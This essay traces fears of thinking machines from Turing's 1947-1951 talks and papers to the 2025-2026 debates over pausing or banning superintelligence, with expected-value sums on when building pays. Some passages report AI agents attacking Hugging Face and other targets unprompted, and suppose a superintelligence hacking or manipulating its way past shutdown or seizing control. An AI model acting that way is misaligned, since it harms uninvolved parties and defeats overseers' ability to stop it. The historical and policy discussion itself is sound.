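# Why thinking machines have been feared: lost work, lost human specialness and lost control

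## What Turing meant by "too dreadful"

People who fear thinking machines expect that machines able to reason as people do would harm the people who made them. They usually fear that machines will take over paid work and upset the societies organised around it, that they will end the human claim to be special, or that they will take control of human affairs and perhaps bring humanity to an end. Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician whose 1936 work laid the foundations of the modern computer, wrote the best-known statement of this fear in philosophy in order to dismiss it.

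In October 1950 the journal *Mind* published Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper on whether machines can think. Turing found that question too vague to argue about, so he asked instead whether a computer could do well at the imitation game. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which.

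Turing then answered nine objections. The second, which he named "Heads in the Sand", reads in full: "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful ..." Turing admitted that few people put it so openly, but he thought the argument "affects most of us who think about it at all". He traced it to pride and a wish for security. In his view, people like to believe that Man is in some way superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to see him shown to be *necessarily* superior, because then he could not lose his position. Turing thought intellectuals probably feel this more strongly than others, since they prize the power of thinking and base their belief in human superiority on it.

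Turing wrote that the argument was not substantial enough to need refuting and that "consolation would be more appropriate". He joked that the objector might look for it in the transmigration of souls, the doctrine that a soul passes at death into another body. The joke may build on his reply to theologians a page earlier, that people who built thinking machines would only be providing "mansions for the souls" that God creates. If so, a person displaced by the machines could hope to come back as one. Turing did not expect to persuade people who held this objection or the theological one. He remarked a little later that they "would probably not be interested in any criteria", including his game.

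Turing wrote little more on the subject in his 1950 paper, and he left open what the dreadful thing would be. The only consequence he named there is that Man might lose "his commanding position", which could mean a place of honour or actual command. He did not mention jobs or any injury a machine might do. But he had been writing and talking about the same resistance to the idea of thinking machines since 1947, and he was much more specific elsewhere.

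### Masters, servants and gibberish

After the war Turing worked at the National Physical Laboratory, a British government laboratory, designing a computer called the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE. In the autumn of 1946 newspapers began using the phrase "electronic brain", after Lord Mountbatten told a meeting of radio engineers about a coming "revolution of the mind". Senior men in the field tried to calm the excitement. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), a study of Turing's humour and its targets, quotes two letters they sent to *The Times*. Douglas Hartree, a computing pioneer, wrote that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Charles Darwin, the laboratory's director and a grandson of the naturalist, promised that they would "in no way replace thought" and would if anything increase the need for it.

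Turing took a different line in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), an annotated collection of his main papers, describes it as the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing estimated that the ACE would do the work of about 10,000 computers, then a word for people who calculated for a living, and he expected large-scale calculation by hand to die out. He divided those who would work with the machine into masters, who would plan its instruction tables, or programs, and servants, who would feed it cards, repair it and collect its data. In time, he expected mechanical and electrical limbs and sense organs to take over the servants' work. The machine would also replace the masters, because once any technique becomes routine, someone can write an instruction table that lets the computer carry it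 out alone.

But the masters might refuse to let the machine steal their jobs. They would then surround their work with mystery and make excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. Turing called such a reaction "a very real danger".

The danger Turing described was obstruction by the masters. In the lecture he expressed no alarm about machines replacing either masters or servants, and he thought the ACE would at first need "a great number of mathematicians of ability" to supply it with problems. Gonçalves reports that Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, connected the word "gibberish" with Darwin's letter and judged it less than tactful. Darwin was the head of the laboratory that employed Turing.

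In his 1948 report for the laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing listed five objections to the idea of an intelligent machine. The first, an early form of "Heads in the Sand", is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have "rivals in intellectual power". Turing thought this was as common among intellectuals as among others, and that intellectuals "have more to lose". The second is a religious belief that trying to build such machines is "Promethean irreverence", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. He dismissed both as "purely emotional". He wrote that argument would hardly shift them, but that actually producing the machines would probably have some effect. This view of his opponents was slightly more hopeful than the one he took two years later.

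The 1950 version leaves out part of objection (a). In that part, Turing wrote that people who admit a machine could rival them all agree that it would be "very disagreeable" if one did. He admitted this possibility himself, so the sentence, read literally, includes him. He then compared it with humanity being superseded by another animal species, which he said would be almost as disagreeable and was indisputably possible in theory. He used this comparison again in 1951, and later readers have taken it for a joke, so it matters for judging how much he was joking.

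### A sonnet in *The Times*

By the summer of 1949 Turing had moved to the University of Manchester, where Geoffrey Jefferson held the chair of neurosurgery. On 9 June Jefferson gave the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", at the Royal College of Surgeons in London. He argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had done so. Turing quoted this passage in 1950, but under another heading, the argument from consciousness, and he treated it with some courtesy.

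Jefferson's oration also included a political and religious warning, which Turing did not address in his 1950 paper. In a passage that Gonçalves quotes, Jefferson warned that the idea of thinking like machines "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and weakens religious beliefs that support good conduct. This comes close to an argument from consequences, the inference that a claim is false because it would be bad if it were true. Turing would soon write that people seldom make that argument openly, but Jefferson, a distinguished surgeon, had nearly done so in a public speech, although he also gave other reasons.

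*The Times* reported the oration the next day and printed Turing's reply on 11 June. He told the paper's reporter that what the public had seen so far was "only a foretaste of what is to come". He saw no reason why the machine should not enter any field that the human intellect normally covers and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not exclude even sonnets, though he granted that the comparison was a little unfair, because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine".

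Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, soon wrote to the paper urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme, and wondered how far the country's rulers might come to share his opinions. Two weeks after the interview, the *British Medical Journal* published the oration with an editorial. According to the editorial, Turing had not ruled out a sonnet by a machine, "though it might require another machine to appreciate it", and had probably not meant this too seriously. Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to the University of Manchester, tried to calm the dispute with a letter in the same issue. He suggested asking whether machines could imitate anything that deserved to be called thought before asking whether they could imitate all kinds of it.

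Turing had joked that another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better than a person would, as readers tend to better appreciate writers of their own kind. The journal's editorial spoiled the joke a little by turning it into something like an admission that the poem would be no good to people. Turing was not joking when he forecast, just before this, that machines would compete on equal terms in every intellectual field.

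This quarrel may be why Turing devised the imitation game. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) points out that in 1948 Turing was relying on the machines themselves to win over his critics. In his reconstruction, the opposition Turing met in 1949, the strongest he had faced, led him to the test. Gonçalves also reads the 1950 paper as partly propaganda, and the text gives this some support, since Turing described two of its paragraphs as "recitations tending to produce belief".

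### The radio talks of 1951

Turing went furthest in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk for a general audience. The BBC broadcast it on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. His mother recalled that he did not listen the first time but found the courage to listen to the repeat.

Most of Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* argues for describing a computer as a brain. Near the end, he turned from the rational arguments to the "irrational" ones. He said many people were extremely opposed to the idea of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea", and he could see why. If a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

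In this passage, people feel humiliated because they have lost their standing, even though they still control the machines and can switch them off.

Turing then returned to a comparison he had made in 1948. Pigs or rats might also supersede humanity one day, he said, but people do not worry about it because they have lived with these animals for so long without seeing them grow much cleverer. If it happened at all, it would take millions of years. The danger from machines was much closer. If it came, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a reasonable cause for anxiety.

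Turing had recommended consolation in 1950, but in the broadcast he declined to offer any. He said that speakers on this subject customarily offered "a grain of comfort" by naming some human trait that no machine could imitate, such as writing good English, being influenced by sex appeal or smoking a pipe. He believed that "no such bounds can be set". He hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines the shape of the human body, because he expected the results to be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

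The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), aired on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. Each week's guest spoke and then faced a panel, whose regular members included Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. The title suited Turing, who was happy to call himself a heretic, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Hodges's website about him.

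In a passage that Gonçalves quotes at length, Turing assumed "for the sake of argument" that intelligent machines were possible, and asked what would follow from building them. He expected opposition from religious people, unless toleration had advanced a good deal since Galileo, and from "intellectuals who were afraid of being put out of a job". He thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say and in keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. Once machine thinking had started, he thought, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. People would therefore have to expect the machines "to take control" at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, which imagines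 machines evolving as living things do.

Turing had changed his mind about work since the 1947 lecture, or at least his emphasis. In the lecture the masters lose their positions, while in the talk the intellectuals keep busy, though only as pupils of the machines. The step to control is the weakest in the passage. Turing gave reasons for expecting machines to become cleverer than people and to go on improving, but he mentioned Butler instead of arguing that they would then be in charge.

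### Three fears

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* separates three worries behind the "too dreadful" objection. The first is that people would lose their best grounds for thinking themselves superior to everything else in the universe, because they would no longer be the only ones able to reason. The second is that machines might replace people, because if machines can think at all, some will very likely think much better than people do. The third is that machines might take over and then enslave or exterminate people.

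Turing's texts fit this division fairly well. The loss of superiority is his main subject in 1948 and 1950, and it is what he meant by feeling "greatly humbled". This fear rests on a belief in human distinctiveness, the idea that people differ in kind from everything else, usually because of some ability such as reason. He wrote about supplanting in two senses. In the 1947 lecture and *A Heretical Theory* it concerns jobs, while in the remark about the pig and the rat it concerns the rank of the whole species. Domination appears only at the end of *A Heretical Theory*. It belongs to what may be called the existential worry, the fear that humanity will permanently lose control of its future to machines or that they will destroy it. In that passage Turing wrote about machines taking control, but not about them destroying humanity.

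Newspapers of the time were less restrained. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the publisher's blog, quotes some of their predictions from the late 1940s and early 1950s. "The controlled monster" would become "the monster in control", and human beings would sink to "degenerate serfs" or die out. Thinking machines would "make many people now essential redundant". When the laboratory put a pilot model of the ACE on show, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Newspapers printed these fears openly, so when Turing wrote that people seldom expressed the objection openly, he must have meant that they seldom offered the fears as a reason for thinking that the machines were impossible.

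A person can also have one of the three fears without the others, so an answer to one may not help with the other two. The listener who can still switch off the machine's power has lost rank but kept control. The master of 1947 loses a job to a machine that rules nobody. Someone could be untroubled by the thought that people are nothing special and still be frightened by the end of *A Heretical Theory*, where Turing expects machines to take control.

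The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that the list fails as an argument that machines cannot think, and that at most it might give someone a reason not to try to build them. The entry does not settle whether there are good reasons to take the worries seriously, which it says would be "a major task". Turing did not try to settle this either. His replies of 1948 and 1950 are about the people who are afraid, what they value and what they stand to lose. He may well have been right about them. But a professor who dreads being replaced can have a selfish motive for the dread and still be about to lose the job, and in 1947 Turing himself thought that the masters' jobs were at risk.

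### How much of it he meant

Turing's readers disagree about how seriously to take his warnings. Copeland, commenting on the ending of *A Heretical Theory*, called its vision of the future "now hackneyed" and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." That is a fair comment on how the imagery had aged by 2004, after half a century of films about robots, but it is less convincing as an account of what Turing was doing in 1951. The reference to *Erewhon* is a flourish, but the care he took in *Can Digital Computers Think?* suggests he was serious. There he put a rough date on the danger, distinguished between degrees of remoteness, and explained why machines called for more concern than pigs.

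Diane Proudfoot found "gentle mockery" in Turing's treatment of out-of-control AI, though with a "serious edge", since he seemed almost to welcome the lesson in humility. Turing made fun of people's reactions to the machines, but not of the forecast itself. His joke about the transmigration of souls was aimed at the objector who would rather not know, the one about gibberish at the expert guarding a position, and the one about a machine that reads sonnets at the critic who had made poetry the test.

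The essay on the Oxford University Press blog puts more weight on the mockery. It argues that Turing was satirising prophets of both doom and utopia, that he signalled his irony by citing Butler, and that the remark about the pig and the rat continued the joke. The scripts do not support this. Turing cites Butler in *A Heretical Theory*, but the pig and the rat appear in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which does not mention Butler, and he had already made the same comparison seriously in his 1948 report. The essay also says that Turing called the prospect "remote", which is only half of what he said. It saw no reason to doubt his 1952 estimate that a computer would need at least a hundred years to pass his test, and concluded that the time to plan for dystopia or utopia was far off. Language models have overtaken that estimate, and Gonçalves (2024) judges in *Passed the Turing Test* that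 they can already pass.

Turing's tone of voice might have helped to settle the matter, but The Aperiodical reports that no recording of him survives. Those who knew him would probably not have trusted his tone anyway. Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician at King's College, Cambridge, remembered him working out a scheme for faking prehistoric cave paintings in mock-serious detail, and wrote that in him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, Ball finds the 1950 paper "steeped in his playful spirit". A joking tone is therefore poor evidence that Turing did not mean what he said.

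A private letter is better evidence of Turing's view, since he had no audience to tease. Around June 1951 he wrote to Beatrice Worsley, another computer pioneer, that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. Nobody would ever make a man that way, he wrote; the result would be "just another species of the thinking genus". Gonçalves printed an excerpt from the letter in his study of the test. Elsewhere Gonçalves describes Turing as only half serious when he counted machines among the species that might rival humanity, but this letter suggests that Turing was mostly serious. Turing also told Worsley that the necessary storage might be more than anyone would ever have, and that even with enough of it people might never find the right program.

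Gonçalves offers the most developed interpretation, treating the whole series of remarks as satire. In his account, it targeted intellectuals in positions of power who would give up independent thought to keep their place, more than the human race. Turing hoped, he argues, that machines would surpass such people and turn them into ordinary workers. Individual owners would raise the machines much as parents raise children, which would help spread power through society.

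The texts largely support Gonçalves about Turing's target. Turing singled out masters or intellectuals in 1947, in 1948, in 1950 and in *A Heretical Theory*, which helps to explain why he could sound so cheerful about a humiliation. But he also had more people in mind than Gonçalves allows. He wrote that the objection of 1950 affects "most of us", and that the unwillingness he described in 1948 is as common outside the educated classes as within them. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that his radio audience would feel humbled "as a species", and did not single out intellectuals.

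The evidence that Turing hoped machines would spread power is much weaker. Gonçalves bases this reading partly on the lecture on masters and servants, where people of both ranks give way to the machine, and partly on a remark Newman remembered, about proud owners who would one day repeat the funny thing "my machine" had said that morning. The remark does suggest that machines would be privately owned, but Turing doesn't say in either passage who would hold power afterwards. In the lecture he predicts that the masters could be replaced, but not who would gain by it. Gonçalves accepts that in practice the power of machine intelligence seems to be concentrating in a few hands, and in his doctoral thesis Gonçalves (2020) acknowledged that the future Turing predicted could be seen as a dystopia as easily as a utopia. *A Heretical Theory* also fits poorly with the hopeful reading, because there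 the machines end up in control and Turing mentions no share for anyone else.

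## Whether dread is a reason to disbelieve or to refrain

The objector in Turing's 1950 paper expects thinking machines to have dreadful consequences and concludes that machines cannot think. Most people who voice this fear today conclude instead that nobody should build such machines, or at least not yet. Gonçalves finds both attitudes among the objections Turing listed in 1948, one about whether intelligent machines could ever exist and the other about whether anyone should make them.

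With its missing step filled in, the argument from consequences runs:

1. If machines could think, the consequences would be dreadful.
2. Nothing so dreadful can happen.
3. Therefore machines cannot think.

The argument for restraint starts from nearly the same premise but needs several more:

1. If machines could think, the consequences would be dreadful, or at least might be.
2. The dreadful outcome is likely enough to take seriously.
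3. Not building the machines would prevent it.
4. The benefits given up are worth less than the harm avoided, once each is weighted by its probability.
5. Others who could build the machines would hold back too.
6. Therefore we should not build them.

Nobody can rely fully on both arguments, because someone who is sure that machines cannot think has nothing to refrain from building.

### Why dread does not make a thing impossible

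The argument from consequences fails at its second premise, because dreadful things often happen. The Black Death, for example, killed at least a third of the people of Europe. A believer might say that God would not allow this particular horror, but would then have to explain why God allowed the plague. A more sensible version of the argument is that people will see the danger and refuse to build the machines. That forecast has no bearing on whether machines can think, and it comes true only if enough people act on the argument for restraint.

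Perhaps the dread is still a kind of evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when it would be. Let T be the claim that machines can think, and D the fact that people dread the idea. Then:

P(T given D) = P(D given T) × P(T) / [P(D given T) × P(T) + P(D given not-T) × P(not-T)]

Suppose someone thinks T is 50% likely, and puts the probability that people would dread thinking machines at 80% whether or not such machines are possible. The formula gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4), or 50%, so the dread does not change the estimate. If the probability of dread were 80% when machines can think and only 60% when they cannot, the estimate would rise to 57%, and dread would count in favour of thinking machines. It would count against them only if it were more likely when they are impossible, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. Butler's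 readers could dread the machines in *Erewhon* in 1872, long before anyone had built an electronic computer, so the feeling cannot depend much on what computers can do.

Fear is better evidence when it comes from people who have examined the thing they fear. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many employees of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. These employees are presumably more likely to believe this if the models are dangerous than if they are not. If they are twice as likely, someone who saw a 10% chance that the models are dangerous should raise that estimate to about 18%.

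### Dismissing the frightened

It is also a mistake to reject a warning because the person giving it is afraid or stands to gain from it. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is an industry's bending of the rules that govern it to its own advantage. A year later, when AI companies were asking for regulation, Vice President JD Vance said the request came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026) points out that this suspicion does not settle whether regulation is necessary.

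Turing feared that people would make an extreme form of the mistake. Early in 1952, while he faced prosecution for a relationship with another man, he described this reasoning in a letter to a friend, which Gonçalves quotes: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think."

If a company's motives would lead it to warn of disaster whether or not one was coming, then by Bayes' rule its warning is not evidence either way. A listener should go back to the estimate he held before hearing the warning, not to a lower one.

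### When restraint pays

The argument for restraint depends on quantities, so it helps to put some in. Suppose that building a thinking machine gains 100 if all goes well and loses 900 if it does not, and that abstaining gives 0. If p is the chance of disaster, building is worth on average 100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p, or 100 − 1,000p. That is more than 0 only if p is below 10%. In general, with a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is G / (G + L), so it falls as the possible loss grows:

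| Loss if it goes wrong | Building pays only if the chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 1% |
| 99,900 | 0.1% |

Two people can therefore agree that the chance of disaster is 5% and still disagree about building, because one is imagining a deep recession and the other the end of humanity. Experts' estimates of the chance also differ by much more than a factor of ten. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* tries to work out how much risk is worth taking, and its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors would accept more risk, even if they valued their own survival.

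The zero for abstaining is also open to dispute. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. Bostrom, a philosopher, considers only the interests of people now alive. They will all die anyway unless medicine improves enormously, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, building it raises their life expectancy even at a chance of catastrophe approaching 97%. By the threshold formula, someone with 40 years to lose and 1,360 to gain should accept any risk below 1,360 / 1,400, or about 97%, if only length of life counts.

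The result of this calculation depends mostly on whom it counts. If it includes the generations that would never be born after an extinction, the loss becomes enormous and the threshold drops towards zero. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that he would not call the narrower view, which leaves them out, the correct one, though it might be a component of a more plausible view. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent.

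So far, abstaining has meant that nobody builds. "Somebody else will do it" is a good reason to build only if building would stop them. Suppose a careless rival will go ahead with a 20% chance of disaster, and everyone shares the result. Abstaining is now worth 80 − 180, or −100. A more careful builder, with a 15% chance of disaster, can expect −50. This builder should have abstained when the alternative was 0, but should now build, provided that getting there first makes the rival stop. If the rival carries on regardless, the world runs both risks. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, and the expected result falls to −220, which is worse than abstaining.

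Both sides would do best if neither built. With these figures they could keep an agreement not to build fairly easily, since neither gains by breaking it as long as the other holds back. They would mainly need a way to check on each other. But if success were worth 200 to the careful builder, building would be worth 35 even with the rival holding back, and the agreement would need a penalty to prevent it.

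A builder can also wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is a mathematical study of when a pause in development lowers the chance of catastrophe. During a pause, no new advances add danger and safety research can reduce it, but existing systems stay dangerous. In an invented example, existing systems add 0.01 a month to the total hazard, H, and the rest of development would add 0.30. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or 26% without a pause. A six-month pause in which researchers learn nothing raises it to 30%. If their work removes roughly a tenth of the remaining danger each month, and the improvement lasts, the chance falls to 19%.

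Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made much the same point about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He compared studying the dangers of advanced AI on that year's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that the models had become good enough to learn from and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

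### Whether repugnance is evidence

Some people feel that making a thinking machine would be wrong even if nobody came to harm. Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, wrote the best-known defence of trusting such feelings, "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay against human cloning. He granted that revulsion is not an argument, but wrote that in crucial cases it is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. He asked whether anyone could fully justify by argument the horror people feel at father-daughter incest or eating human flesh, and whether failing to do so would make that horror suspect.

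Kass is right that moral arguments come to an end, usually at a premise that people accept because denying it appals them. But it is hard to tell wise repugnance from the unwise kind. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), traced disgust largely to a fear of contamination, and described how majorities have used it against Jews, women, gay men and people of low caste to keep them down. The law under which a court convicted Turing in 1952 owed much to that kind of disgust. Kass himself argued in the early 1970s against in vitro fertilisation, which has since given millions of couples children.

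Repugnance is evidence that an act is wrong if people feel it more often towards wrong acts than towards harmless ones. It is a reliable guide to murder and cannibalism but a poor one to unfamiliar medicine and unfamiliar people, so it may also be a poor guide to thinking machines, which are unfamiliar too. The machines that repel people most may not be the most dangerous. Turing expected people to find artificial human bodies unpleasant, but a program running unseen in a data centre could do far more damage than a humanlike robot. A strong aversion is a reason to look for what might be wrong with building thinking machines, but it should count for less if a long search finds nothing.

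### Stopping until it is safe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training any AI more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The institute launched its next appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed.

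The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But it does shift the burden of proof, because a builder who follows the sums above may go ahead after privately judging the risk low enough, while the signatories want the builder to convince scientists and the public first.

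Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, opposes the Statement. He debated it with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the institute, on *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a programme hosted by Liron Shapira. Ball argued that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover machines that people want, such as one that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and outdid every lawyer and programmer without endangering anyone. He also argued that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of one. Under a ban, he said, only an officially approved group could do that, and its monopoly might itself be dangerous. He doubted that other countries would cooperate with a ban.

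Tegmark replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society will not accept and make each company show independent experts that its system is unlikely to cause them. Similarly, the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark wrote that the precise wording of laws can wait until there is political will to pass them.

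Ball answered that aviation regulators check the parts of an aircraft against known standards, but that it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a machine that can do almost anything. He expected businesses threatened by AI to use any licensing system to keep useful products off the market. But he conceded that the threat of lawsuits cannot deal with the worst outcomes, because the damages would exceed what any company could pay, and Tegmark asked who would be left to receive the money if humanity were extinct.

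Tegmark answers the problem of definition better than the problem of testing. A reactor designer can calculate the chance of a meltdown from well-understood physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. That uncertainty makes it harder both to lift a ban and to justify going ahead. Waiting to intervene until the machine exists looks worse still. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review, finds little promise in plans to shut a superintelligence down or keep weapons from it, since it might well hack or manipulate its way past such measures.

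In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Ball leaves only a choice between building superintelligence as soon as possible and giving some global body unchecked power. Mowshowitz signed the Statement and sees it as a way for people to learn how many others share their opposition before anyone settles on a policy.

### Slowing down together

The debate among people who build AI now centres on whether others would hold back too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say when to use them. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that "no individual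 actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Another, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reports.

Amodei, who also signed, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group with similar flaws could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

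On 30 November he followed this with an outline for legislation that included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block unsafe models, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

Amodei still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, since the chance depends on how carefully people build. In the worked example, a builder who cuts the risk from 15% to 5% turns an expected loss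 of 50 into an expected gain of 50. But the example doesn't establish whether three extra months would cut the risk that much.

His doubts about whether others would stop have some support. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given China reason for suspicion. He wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead and backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). The two governments have at least begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

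### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered the September essay with "go ahead". In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He wrote that demanding their preferred regulations first would "look like blackmail of the public and the political system".

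The first part of this is a fair challenge. A company well ahead of its rivals can hold back for as long as its lead lasts without letting a more careless developer overtake it, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's closest rivals, and some agreements between them to slow down might break competition law. Their lead over everyone else would also run out eventually. Sacks himself thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

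He again called the November plan "regulatory capture", arguing that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while the makers of small, specialised models cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026) makes a similar case, and adds that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, has financial and family links to Anthropic. These objections could be sound even if the danger is real, because a rule can both reduce a risk and enrich established firms. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recommended thresholds to protect start-ups when Sacks first made the charge in 2025. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

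Other critics want stricter rules because they distrust the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal regulations are in place. Sanders compared the industry to a driver speeding towards a cliff who needs to brake, not just ease off the accelerator, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

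The same article quotes researchers who think the November plan could fail to achieve its own aims. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval might let companies carry on as before, now with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. To test the company's sincerity, he proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

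## How machines replace workers, and what has been measured

Economists had been arguing about machines and jobs for more than a century before Turing predicted that the masters would resist losing their jobs. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed the machines they blamed for low pay and lost work. Many economists of the time thought the Luddites were mistaken, because workers displaced by a machine would find work in another trade. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, had agreed, but he changed his mind in "On Machinery", a chapter he added in 1821 to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

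Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000. He keeps £7,000 of it in buildings and tools and spends £13,000 a year on workers, who produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, leaving him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce £7,500 of goods. He is no poorer, but after taking his usual £2,000 to live on, he has only £5,500 to employ workers the following year, instead of £13,000. He has no reason to regret this as long as the machine earns him his usual profit. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error". He still advised against discouraging machinery, because that would drive capital abroad, and he expected cheaper goods to help capitalists save and hire again.

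John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He meant unemployment that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high and people would work about fifteen hours a week. Incomes have risen roughly as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less than he predicted.

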